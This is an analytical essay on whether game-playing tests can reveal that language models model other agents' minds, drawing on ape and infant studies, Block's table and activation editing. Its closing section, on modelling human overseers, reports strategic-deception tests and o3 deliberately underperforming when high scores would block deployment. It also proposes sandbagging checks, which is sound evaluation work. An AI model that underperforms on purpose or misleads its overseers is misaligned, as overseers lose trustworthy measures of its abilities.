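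Language models don't always respond to their own payoffs. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In one of the games, the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. In an altered version, the responder got 40 points for refusing, so the responder should have refused any offer below 40.

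Each model faced a fixed schedule of offers between 10 and 50 points, and refusing an offer earned 40. Only a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model in the group trained to reason, set its threshold correctly, refusing offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepting offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the usual human habit of refusing less than about a third. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points.

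The responder in this game can see the offer, so it has nothing to predict. These models failed at an earlier step, working out which of their own moves has the higher payoff. A model with that weakness might correctly predict that its opponent will now choose B and still reply with A. An experimenter should therefore change the player's own payoffs first, and draw conclusions from changes to the opponent's payoffs only for players that respond correctly to the first change.

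### Carrying an opponent into a new game

Renaming the moves is a better test when the player already knows something about the opponent that holds whatever the moves are called. Ismail Guennouni and Maarten Speekenbrink published two experiments of this kind with people in 2022. Their computer opponents reasoned at level 1 or level 2. A level 1 opponent played whatever would beat the person's last move. A level 2 opponent expected the person to play whatever would beat its own last move, and played whatever would beat that. Both chose at random in 10% of rounds.

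In the first experiment, 52 people each played three games of 50 rounds against one of these opponents. They played rock-paper-scissors first, then fire-water-grass, which is the same game with new names. Water beats fire, grass beats water and fire beats grass. In the last game, both players picked a number from 1 to 5, and a player won by picking exactly one higher than the other, with 1 beating 5. The opponent reasoned at the same level in all three games.

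A table of what follows each move is useless in a new game because none of its entries refer to the new moves, so someone relying on one should start each game at chance. Guennouni and Speekenbrink looked at rounds 2 to 6, since in the first round the opponent had no last move to reason from. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, people averaged 0.06 in rock-paper-scissors, which doesn't differ detectably from zero. They then averaged 0.24 in fire-water-grass and 0.15 in the numbers game, both clearly above zero. People therefore brought some useful knowledge from the earlier games, but they scored far below the 0.90 that the best reply in every round would have earned.

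The second experiment made the test harder. Each of 50 people played both opponents in every game, so a single strategy would no longer work against both. The experimenters counterbalanced which opponent came first. People could look back at earlier rounds against the same opponent. The third game was now a penalty shootout, in which the person aimed left, right or centre and the goalkeeper saved the shot by choosing the same direction.

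| Average score in rounds 2–6 | First opponent met | Second opponent met |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Fire-water-grass | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Penalty shootout | 0.30 | 0.28 |

All of these except the 0.07 are significantly above zero, on a scale where random play averages zero in every game.

Everyone played the games in the same order, so general practice could have raised the later scores. Guennouni and Speekenbrink reply that practice should also have raised scores from the first opponent to the second within a game, and they found no reliable difference. Still, people scored 0.14 in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent they had never met, after 20 rounds against a different one, which suggests a small effect of practice.

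Guennouni and Speekenbrink also fitted models to the choices. One was a reinforcement learner that kept a score for each move after each combination of last moves. Another estimated the opponent's level and carried that estimate into the next game. Over the whole session, reinforcement learning was the best single model for the most people, followed by random play. The model that estimated levels was the best fit for few people.

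That ranking is hard to reconcile with the early scores, because this reinforcement learner carries nothing over from one game to the next. Comparing the fits round by round resolves the conflict. Early in the later games, the model that inferred the opponent's level generally predicted people's moves best, and reinforcement learning overtook it as the rounds went on. A comparison over the whole session gives the early rounds little weight because there are few of them, even though the two models' predictions differ most in those rounds. A combined model that could switch between strategies fitted better than one that couldn't, by 157 points on the Bayesian information criterion in the first experiment and 16 in the second.

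### A rule that also transfers

People could have done well in the new games by following a rule about moves, without considering what the opponent expected. One such rule is "find the move that beats my last move, then play the move that beats that one". After rock, the player finds paper and plays scissors. After fire, the player finds water and plays grass, and after 3, the player finds 4 and plays 5. This rule gives the winning reply to the level-1 opponent in all three games, and it requires knowing only which move beats which.

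Guennouni and Speekenbrink consider two even simpler rules. Against level 1, a player can choose the move that their own last move would have beaten. Against level 2, they can copy the opponent's last move. Both shortcuts work in rock-paper-scissors and fire-water-grass, which have three moves in a cycle, but fail in the numbers game, which has five. For example, after playing 3, a person using the first shortcut picks 2 against the level 1 opponent's 4, which is a tie. Early success in the numbers game is therefore evidence against the shortcuts, but it doesn't rule out the longer rule.

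The penalty shootout, which was meant to be a harder test, rules out a player who has only learned to go one step back around a circle of moves, because its moves don't form a circle. But the longer rule, "play what beats the move that beats my last shot", still gives the right answer. A dive in the same direction beats the last shot, and a shot in any other direction beats that dive.

Habits from the earlier games would also work in the shootout. In rock-paper-scissors, the winning reply to the level-1 opponent always differs from the player's own last move. A player who keeps changing direction in the shootout beats the level-1 goalkeeper in about 97% of rounds, compared with 67% for random shots. The level-2 goalkeeper avoids the direction of its last dive, so copying its last move also wins about 97% of the time. The shootout is therefore only a partial answer to the objection.

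Guennouni and Speekenbrink argue that copying the opponent is the easier of the two shortcuts, so people using shortcuts should have done better against the level 2 opponent than the level 1 opponent. In the first experiment, participants did better against level 1. In the second, they did better against level 2 in rock-paper-scissors but against level 1 in the shootout. Many participants described the opponent's strategy in terms of recursive reasoning. This is some evidence that they thought about it that way, but people can also describe a rule in those words after finding that it works.

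Changing what the goalkeeper can see would separate the two explanations. Suppose a person aims left in round 9 while the level-1 goalkeeper watches, and right in round 10 while a screen hides the shot and its result from the goalkeeper. The last shot the goalkeeper saw went left, so it dives left in round 11. The rule about moves avoids the direction of the person's actual last shot, which was right, and this leaves a one-in-two chance of shooting left, straight at the goalkeeper. A person who keeps track of what the goalkeeper knows avoids the left. The goggles test for apes also changes what another individual can see. Only the first few screened rounds would count, because a large enough table could learn what usually happens after the screen goes up.

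### Announcements in words

A language model could pass the announced payoff change test without inferring anything about this opponent. Its training text has many players who choose the higher payoff, so reading that B now pays 3 may be enough for it to predict B. The four announcements rule out the simplest associations, but a model could still pass by associating the larger number with the opponent's choice.

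An opponent with an unusual goal could separate a simple learning rule from an opponent model. Suppose the player learns that the opponent is trying to finish with as few points as possible. Option A gives the opponent 1 point and option B gives it 2, and it has chosen A for 20 rounds. The experimenter then lowers B to 0. A player that models the opponent's goal should predict a switch to B, while one that relies on the usual association between high payoffs and choices should predict A.

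There is some evidence that familiar patterns interfere with this kind of calculation. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding solved examples to the prompt lowered success on two-by-two games from 34% to 10%. It suggests that the examples triggered template-matching instead of calculation.

By contrast, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) includes a reasoning trace in which a model derives an opponent's move from payoffs alone, with no earlier moves to copy. Each player names a number up to 70 and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for being exactly two below the opponent or 8 for being one below. The model starts with a level-0 player who takes 70 and subtracts two for each further level. This gives 60 for a level-5 opponent, so the model replies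 with 58. The right step is one in the best-known version of this game, so an answer memorised from that version would have failed. However, the model was told the opponent's level, which Guennouni and Speekenbrink's participants had to work out for themselves.

Language models seem much weaker when they have to infer such facts from play. In one condition of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and the model had to identify the type by working out how each would play at equilibrium and comparing that with the opponent's moves. Three open-weight models did worse at this than at matching the moves to one of two stated strategies, and sometimes scored close to chance. Yet the larger models chose the best reply more often here than in the easier conditions. One explanation the paper offers is that they acted directly on the opponent's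 past moves and the stated payoffs, without identifying the type.

Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4, using recorded games of hide-and-seek. They had the model report what the opponent expected it to do, then replaced that report with the true value from the simulator. Over the same 54 decisions, the model's choices matched the best move 66.7% of the time with its own reports and 96.3% with the true values. True values also worked better than shuffled ones, so the improvement did not come only from having an extra number. In a separate set of 24 matches, the model's reports of the opponent's belief were less accurate than answering 50% every time.

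So a model like GPT-5.4 might well pass when the change is announced, because the announcement states the crucial fact. A pass would show that it can use a stated fact about an opponent's payoffs. To test whether it can learn such facts for itself, the experimenter would have to withhold them, as in Guennouni and Speekenbrink's games, where nobody told the players how deeply the opponent reasoned.

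Recent studies have changed the names of moves, their payoffs, or both. Sohail and colleagues called the moves of rock-paper-scissors J, Q and Z for language models, but they did so from the first round, so the models never had to apply what they had learned under one set of names to another. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma by constants such as 0.1. This leaves every best reply the same, but for Hedge it is equivalent to changing the learning rate. Bin Tareaf changed both the payoffs and the names, but between separate runs. He also found that listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, so any test that renames or rearranges moves needs a control in which the change should make no difference.

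None of these studies changes only the opponent's payoffs partway through a match, after a run of moves that suggests the opposite of what the new payoffs favor. No one seems to have run this test on language models yet, and it would take only 252 moves per model (twelve matches of 21 rounds).

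## Can any behavioural test show that there is a model of a mind inside?

A language model that gets all twelve of those matches right may have attributed a goal to the opponent, or it may only associate the higher payoff with the opponent's choice. Researchers who study animal minds have argued for decades about whether any experiment can distinguish between these two kinds of explanation.

### The logical problem

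The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* traces systematic experiments in this area to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Many later experiments tested whether a chimpanzee knows what another individual can see, which is a simpler ability than understanding beliefs. For example, a low-ranking chimpanzee may avoid food that a dominant rival can see.

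Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out two explanations of such results. Let $s$ be an observable situation, such as the rival facing the food with nothing in between. Let $c$ be the rival's mental state of seeing the food, and $b$ its behaviour of taking it. The low-ranking chimpanzee might reason in either of these ways:

- Mindreading: $s \to c \to b$
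- Behaviour-reading: $s \to b$

Nobody can observe $c$ directly, so a mindreader has to infer it from $s$. But an animal that knows both links in the first chain also knows that $s$ leads to $b$, which is all it needs to predict the rival. Every successful mindreading experiment therefore has a behaviour-reading explanation. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk concluded in 2004 that the experimental techniques then popular "cannot add a single bit of evidence" specifically for the view that chimpanzees reason about mental states. Derek Penn and Povinelli argued in 2007 that researchers must first rule out the behaviour-reading explanation. The philosopher Robert Lurz later surveyed the main experiments and, according to a review in American Scientist, found that none rules it out.

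The sceptics accept most of the data. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees generally didn't distinguish between a person who could see them and one who couldn't. Later experiments found that they did, including several that controlled for cues such as where the other individual was looking. Penn and Povinelli agree that chimpanzees act as if they understand that others can see things, but disagree with most of their colleagues about how the chimpanzees do it.

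### The goggles test

Most animals have had many chances to watch how others behave around closed eyes and solid barriers, so they could have learned rules about both. In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that rules this out. The animal first tries on unfamiliar goggles and discovers whether it can see through them. It then watches another individual wearing the same goggles. It has never seen how anyone behaves in them, so it has to predict what the wearer will do from its own experience of seeing or not seeing.

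Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011), in *Do 18-months-olds really attribute mental states to others?*, ran the test with infants. One group wore an opaque blindfold, and the other wore a trick blindfold that looked the same but was transparent. Each infant then watched a puppet remove a hidden object while an actor wore the kind of blindfold the infant had worn. The infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the place where the actor had last seen the object, as if they expected her to search there, but the other group didn't. Senju and colleagues point out that the infants hadn't seen themselves or anyone else wearing the blindfolds beforehand, so they couldn't have learned a rule about how blindfolded people behave.

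Eight years later, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans with a fabric barrier instead of a blindfold. For about half of the apes the barrier was opaque. For the others it was see-through at close range, although it looked opaque from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video, in which:

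1. A character in the video hides an object in one of two boxes while an actor watches.
2. The actor goes behind the barrier.
3. The character moves the object to the other box, then takes it away altogether.
4. The actor returns and reaches towards the middle, between the boxes, for six seconds.

An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked during the reach. Those that had experienced the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box, where the actor should have believed the object to be. The others showed no preference. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033), but it comes from only 30 apes, because the other 17 looked at neither box. The apes' first looks didn't differ between groups (p = 0.46). With two measures, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 by luck can be as high as 10%. Kano and colleagues reply that in other studies, looking time has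 given more consistent results than first looks, and that the preference in the opaque group matches one they had found in an earlier experiment.

Heyes also worried that infants who knew the blindfold was transparent might have found it less distracting and so been more likely to notice the puppet removing the object. Kano and colleagues checked for this in their apes and found no difference between the groups in attention to the object or the barrier.

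The logical problem remains in a weaker form. An ape could learn from its own experience that the barrier blocks a line of sight, and then apply a rule that individuals search for things in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But the rule is now quite elaborate, because the ape has to record where each individual last had a clear view of the object, keep that record after the object moves, and use it to predict a search. This is close to what Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill call registering, a belief-like state that a simple mindreading system could track without understanding beliefs in general.

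Failures are hard to interpret too. Chimpanzees in earlier versions of the test failed when they had to choose whether to beg for food from a person in a see-through mask or one in an opaque mask, but they passed when they had to steal food from a competitor. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a failure in dogs. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* tested human adults and found no sign that another person's belief influenced them automatically. Adults know that someone in a blindfold can't see, so a player can fail this sort of test and still have the ability.

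An experimenter could build a goggles test into a game like the penalty shootout. The player first plays goalkeeper behind a red screen and a blue screen, and finds that one hides the shots. The colours swap roles for half of the players. Each player then shoots at a goalkeeper who stands behind one of the screens. If a player expects from the first round that the goalkeeper will respond only to visible shots, the player can't have learned this by watching goalkeepers behind that screen. If the player is a language model, the names of the screens should not hint at which one blocks the view, because its training text contains many sentences about what people can see through glass and curtains.

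### Many tasks at once

The behaviour-reading explanation looks simpler than the mindreading one. *Snipping or Editing?* reconstructs the philosopher Elliott Sober's version of this point. On both explanations, the low-ranking chimpanzee forms beliefs about the dominant one's behaviour. Mindreading adds a step in which it also forms beliefs about the dominant one's mind.

With more tasks, a mindreader can need fewer links than a behaviour-reader needs rules. Suppose there are four signs that a rival can see some food and three things the rival might then do. A behaviour-reader needs a rule for each combination of sign and behaviour, or 12 rules. A mindreader needs four links from the signs to "it sees the food" and three from there to the behaviours, or seven links. With only one sign and one behaviour, the behaviour-reader needs one rule and the mindreader needs two links.

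A mindreader who discovers a fifth sign of seeing has to learn only one new link to make all three predictions, whereas a behaviour-reader has to learn three new rules. Hoehn's explicit poker model had the same advantage as the mindreader, since one observation changed its estimates for many decisions at once. Experimenters can test for this difference by teaching the player a new sign in one situation and then checking its first response in the others.

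Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers add that behaviour-readers' rules are made up after the fact. In the passage Halina quotes, they complain that the account can "predict" new findings only after someone has discovered them. A contributor to the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* similarly objects that people can invent such a rule for nearly any data.

Halina goes further and argues that the same logical problem arises for unobservable things in general. The philosopher Carl Hempel noted in 1958 that if a theory uses unobservable things to connect observations, one can always replace it with a law that connects the observations directly. One could remove electrons from physics this way, but few people doubt electrons for that reason. Halina recommends looking for what a collection of experiments has in common. If chimpanzees treat closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier alike,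 and these situations share only the fact that the other individual can't see, then seeing is the best candidate for what the chimpanzees are tracking.

Lurz replies that the situations could also share "direct line of gaze". An animal that uses this idea also needs only seven links, so counting links can't distinguish it from a mindreader. Cameron Buckner argued in 2014 that the researchers also disagree about what makes an internal state represent seeing rather than the evidence for seeing, and that more experiments can't settle that disagreement.

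Halina's argument works less well for language models than for apes. She says that we should take behaviour-reading seriously if the sceptics have independent reasons to expect particular rules. They have offered few such reasons for apes, but there are some for language models. The models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people act on what they see and want, and we know that they pick up shallow regularities, such as a preference for the option named A. A model that passes one familiar kind of test may well have learned a rule for it, but that explanation is less plausible if the model passes many tests with little in common, including some unlike anything in its training text.

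### Block's table

An animal or a language model could at least learn rules of this kind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case to show that no amount of correct behaviour guarantees intelligence. He imagined a huge team of programmers writing down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always answers sensibly. A machine stores the list. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line.

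This machine would answer any question sensibly for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

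He estimates that the list would contain about $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as a capacity to behave sensibly. For short games, though, such a table is practical. To cover every match in the twelve-match test, it would need an entry for each possible history of an opponent who chooses between A and B for 20 rounds, and then for each of the four announcements. That comes to about 5.2 million entries, which would fit on a phone. Someone who knew the right answers could fill in the table, and a player using it would pass the test.

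For 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the lookup table would need about $2.6 \times 10^{47}$ entries, which rules it out. A player that does well over a large and varied sample of these histories must therefore be computing its moves in some more compact way. However, the transition table from earlier in the report is also compact, since it handles all of these histories with nine counts. Block makes the related point that people who require an intelligent system to avoid such explosive growth have already put a condition on what goes on inside it.

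Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes the conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, so we don't need to look at its internal processes.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a state's role in a system makes it the mental state it is, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist can agree with Block about the table, because its stored lines don't interact the way beliefs and desires do. No entry combines with another to produce a new conclusion. Block's example is more of a problem for the more behavioural functionalists he also had in mind, who hold that internal differences are irrelevant if they would never affect behaviour.

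On the functionalist view, a player has an agent model if something inside it changes with evidence about what the opponent has seen and helps the player predict what the opponent will do. The prediction must also draw on what the player thinks the opponent wants, and it must guide the player's reply. Either a silicon chip or a brain could do this. An ape that tracks lines of sight would have a simple agent model if its record of them played enough of this role.

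### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. The term remains ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, but Richens and colleagues define it precisely as an approximation of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation.

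They consider an agent that receives a goal and then chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. From the actions of any such agent, with $n$ greater than 1, one can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

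$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is two thirds and the failure rate is 10%, the estimate is within 22 percentage points of the truth for goals of depth 11, 7 points for depth 101, and about 2 points for depth 1,001. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore reflect its environment more accurately.

In the proof, we offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose an opponent plays rock two thirds of the time, and the agent can bet that rock will come up at most $k$ times in the next 100 rounds or that it will come up more than $k$ times. When $k$ is low, a competent agent bets on "more than $k$". As we raise $k$, it switches its bet at around 67, so we can infer that rock has a probability of about 67% without looking inside the agent or asking it for a forecast. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are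 almost equally good, so the estimate has some error.

The theorem also assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe them fully;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, and never change;
- the agent has at least two actions and doesn't randomise.

Real agents may fail completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent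 can't fully observe and to agents with less general abilities.

### What the theorem can recover in a game

In a repeated game against a scripted opponent, the opponent is the environment. If its rule depends only on the last moves, we can treat those moves as the state. The probabilities we recover are then those of the opponent's next move after each combination of last moves. They form a model of the opponent's policy, and a transition table estimates the same probabilities. The theorem gives us no reason to think that the agent attributes a belief or a goal to the opponent.

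The assumptions are harder to meet when the opponent learns. A fictitious player's response depends on counts of past moves, which only go up. If we make those counts part of the state, the game can never return to an earlier state, which breaks one of the assumptions. If we leave them out, the opponent's probabilities change over time, which breaks another. The extension to hidden states may help with opponents whose estimates the player can't see. But a hidden state in this sense is whatever helps predict the next move, so recovering one wouldn't show whether the agent treats it as a belief.

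Ordinary play also involves far fewer and simpler goals than the theorem requires. Someone playing for points has a single goal, and against an opponent that doesn't react to them, they need to consider only the next round. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent with only such one-step goals needn't have learned the probabilities, even if it plays perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who correctly settles on paper shows only that the opponent plays rock at least a third of the time and scissors at most a third. The opponent could be playing rock 40% of the time or always. To learn more about the probabilities the player has learned, an experimenter would have to set many different goals, such as the bets on how often rock will come up, and offering such a bet is close to asking the player for a forecast.

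The theorem doesn't answer Block either. A giant table that gave a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and we could recover the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but doesn't show how the agent uses it, for example whether it plans. Hedge's totals are a smaller example of the same issue, because we can calculate the opponent's move counts from them even though Hedge makes no forecast.

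### Reading a network's activations

Researchers can look inside an artificial system. A neural network passes its input through many layers of numbers, called activations. To find out whether these numbers contain particular information, researchers train a probe, usually a simple formula for predicting that information from the activations.

Tambet Matiisen and colleagues, in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), trained several networks to cover different spots on a two-dimensional map, each going to a spot the others weren't heading for. A linear probe could predict from one network's activations where the others would end up. But when the researchers replaced some of the networks with agents that had fixed goals, the remaining networks coordinated badly. Each had come to favour particular spots during training. Some of the probe's success could therefore have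 come from a policy model, meaning information about which network usually goes where.

Even a perfect probe can't show that a system uses the information it contains. A probe would easily find the predictions in the memory of Riemer and colleagues' table-based learner, yet we could erase them without changing any of its moves. A probe may also supply some of the information itself. Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe to find a world model, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe, or the two together.

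Researchers can also design a network to represent its opponent's intentions. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) found that no single kind of information, such as the opponent's next action, represents intentions well in every task. Their system learns a mixture of several representations, one of which keeps the information about the opponent that best predicts the system's own future rewards. This improves play, but information that helps the system earn rewards needn't correspond to anything the opponent intends. Labelling part of a network "intention" is therefore not evidence that the network represents the opponent's intentions.

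### Editing a belief

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues first showed that a linear probe could read the status of a belief from different agents' points of view in the activations of language models. When they manipulated these representations, the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed dramatically, which is better evidence that the models use them than a probe alone. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues propose a mechanism by which language models track beliefs, which they call a lookback.

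A large change in performance after an edit to a network isn't enough to show that it contains a model of a mind, because almost any serious damage will lower its scores. The edit has to change the model's answers in the specific way that a different belief would. Even a model that answers questions well may not use the same representation to choose its moves in a game. In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, how well models predicted other players' moves differed greatly from how well they played.

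The example with the false notice shows what a convincing result in a game would look like. The opponent earns 2 points for A and 1 for B, but it has just read a false notice that B pays 3. A researcher finds where a language model represents the opponent's belief about B, and replaces those activations with ones from a match in which the opponent believes that B pays 1. To check the effect, the researcher varies two other things: whether the opponent wants many points or few, and whether the player earns points for matching the opponent's move or for differing from it. If the edited activations really serve as the opponent's belief, the model's reply should change like this:

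| Opponent wants | Player is paid for | Reply before the edit | Reply after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many points | Matching | B | A |
| Many points | Differing | A | B |
| Few points | Matching | A | B |
| Few points | Differing | B | A |

An edit that made the model more likely to answer A would produce the right change in only the first and last rows. If the researcher had found a prediction of the opponent's move instead of a belief, changing it from B to A would work in the first two rows but do nothing in the other two, where the prediction is already A. Only an edit to a representation that the model combines with the opponent's goal, and then with the player's own payoffs, would produce the right change in all four rows.

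Some controls are still necessary. After the edit, the model should still report that B really gives the opponent 1 point, since the edit was supposed to change only what the opponent believes. An equally large edit elsewhere in the network shouldn't have the same effect. The replacement should also work when the opponent in the other match got its belief in a different way, such as from a conversation instead of a notice. This last control applies Halina's advice about varied situations to the system's internals, and it helps rule out that the activations represent only the presence of a notice.

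Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from such edits can be circular. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone changes its representations practically assumes that it already has a causal model. The warning matters most when a researcher takes sensible adaptation for granted. Here the researcher would measure adaptation, and the system could fail in any of the four rows. But a failure wouldn't show that the system lacks an agent model, because the researcher may have edited the wrong activations or only one of several copies of the information.

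A success would meet the definition that Penn and Povinelli themselves proposed in 2007. They asked for an internal variable that reliably varies with another individual's cognitive state and that the animal uses. Nobody can edit an ape's representation of a rival's belief this precisely, so ape researchers have to rely on behaviour across many tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight language model and edit its activations, but for most commercial models only the company that runs them can do this.

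## What would a pass or a fail say about modelling human overseers?

An overseer is a person who checks an AI system's work, such as a contractor who rates answers during training, an engineer who reviews code or a tester who looks for dangerous behaviour. A system that can work out what its overseers believe and want is better able both to explain itself to them and to mislead them. A score against scripted opponents is convenient to obtain, but it may not show whether a model has this ability.

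### How an overseer differs from a script

Suppose an AI system writes weekly reports for a reviewer who approves long ones and rejects short ones. This reviewer is nearly a constant opponent. Over five reports, win-stay lose-shift and fictitious play each average 4.5 approvals, and Hedge, tuned for five rounds, averages about 4.1. So when there are only two options, simple learning rules can do fairly well even in a short match.

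When a system has many options, a bare rejection gives it little information about which one the reviewer wants. If the system can write in 20 styles and the reviewer approves only one, win-stay lose-shift averages 0.7 approvals in five reports. Fictitious play would average about 4 if the reviewer named the style they wanted each time. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's move provides this information because it shows what every other move would have earned.

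Delay does more damage to win-stay lose-shift. Suppose each verdict arrives one report late, and the system applies it to the style it used last. If its first two reports are short, the rejection of the first makes it switch to long. The rejection of the second then makes it switch back to short. The long report's approval arrives next, so it stays with short. The system keeps repeating this cycle of one long report and two short ones, and the reviewer approves a third of its work, compared with half if it had chosen styles at random.

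The table shows whether each rule can still win approval.

| Difference | Win-stay lose-shift | Fictitious play | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few repetitions | Yes, with few options | Yes, if the reviewer reveals what they wanted | As for fictitious play, but slower |
| Late verdicts | Can do worse than chance | Yes, after the delay | Yes, after the delay |
| No verdicts | No | No | No |
| Reviewer sees only part of the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
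| Reviewer's standards change | Yes, after one rejection if there are two options | Slowly | Slowly |
| Reviewer has a lasting false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer has a new false belief | No | No | No |

If the reviewer reads only the first page, all three rules will adapt to what the reviewer wants there, and nothing will improve the rest of the report. If the reviewer has a lasting false belief, such as that long reports are more careful, it will affect the verdicts, and a system can benefit from it without representing it. But if the reviewer opens this week's report thinking that it covers last month's data, earlier verdicts won't help. To predict that mistake or warn the reviewer about it, the system has to take account of what the reviewer believes.

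One reviewer may see only a few reports, but a company that trains a model on ratings pools the judgements of many people, which gives a generic learner as much feedback as a very long match would.

### From beating bots to modelling overseers

"It beats the bots, so it can model its overseers" leaves out at least four premises:

1. The system won by predicting the bots' moves, and not only by keeping scores for its own.
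2. It derived those predictions from beliefs or goals that it attributed to the bots.
3. It could do the same for a person, from the evidence it gets about its overseers.
4. It would use the result in its ordinary work.

Hedge passes a counterbalanced test without the first, and a transition table passes without the second. GPT-5.4's reports of its opponent's beliefs were less accurate than answering 50% every time, which is a reason to doubt the third even for a simple scripted opponent. Llama 2 predicted its opponent well but played badly, so the fourth needs separate evidence.

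A pass is stronger evidence of an agent model when systems without one rarely pass. Suppose we start by giving a system a 50% chance of having an agent model. If systems with one pass 95% of the time and systems without one pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that probability to only 51%. If systems without one passed only 5% of the time, a pass would raise it to 95%. Matches with announced payoff changes might come closer to the second case, but we don't know how often language models without an agent model would pass.

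Developers do use repeated games in safety research. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) includes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma among its test environments. The researchers pushed the model to pursue a goal and tested whether it would use strategic deception to maximise its score. They make no claim about how well the model predicts the other player. The work is a research post rather than a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks when releasing it. To cite game scores in a system card as evidence about a model's ability to model overseers, a developer would have to support all four premises.

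### Failing without lacking the ability

A fail is no easier to interpret. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies to machines an old distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They know about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides it.

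Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but no grammar. Firestone concludes that we can more safely say an ability is missing if the creature still fails after we have removed the obstacles to showing it.

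The prompt is a common obstacle for language models. GPT-4.1 did far better in the inspection game when the experimenters asked it to predict its opponent's move first, so testing it only without that request would have underestimated how well it could play. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the same point about AI tests in general, and cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can hide what a model can do. Before reporting a fail, an experimenter should therefore try several prompts, give the model room to reason and check that it can work out a best reply when told the opponent's move. If the model still fails, the case for a missing ability becomes stronger, as it did with Nim.

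A model might also fail on purpose. In one of OpenAI's environments, the model answers questions after learning that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. There, o3 deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in capabilities-focused training, and the released version did so in 10.8%.

A very low score wouldn't show that a model is losing on purpose, since fictitious play also does worse than chance against a simple cycle. A better check is to reverse the incentive. OpenAI ran a second version of its environment in which scores *below* the threshold blocked deployment, and compared how often the model wrote about being evaluated. The rate rose significantly over training only in the version that gave the model a reason to score badly. In a game test, the experimenter could tell the model before half of the matches that winning will lead to restrictions, and before the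 other half that losing will. A model that can't beat the bots should fail in both halves. If it fails only when winning would lead to restrictions, the low score doesn't measure its ability.

### Adapting without an agent model

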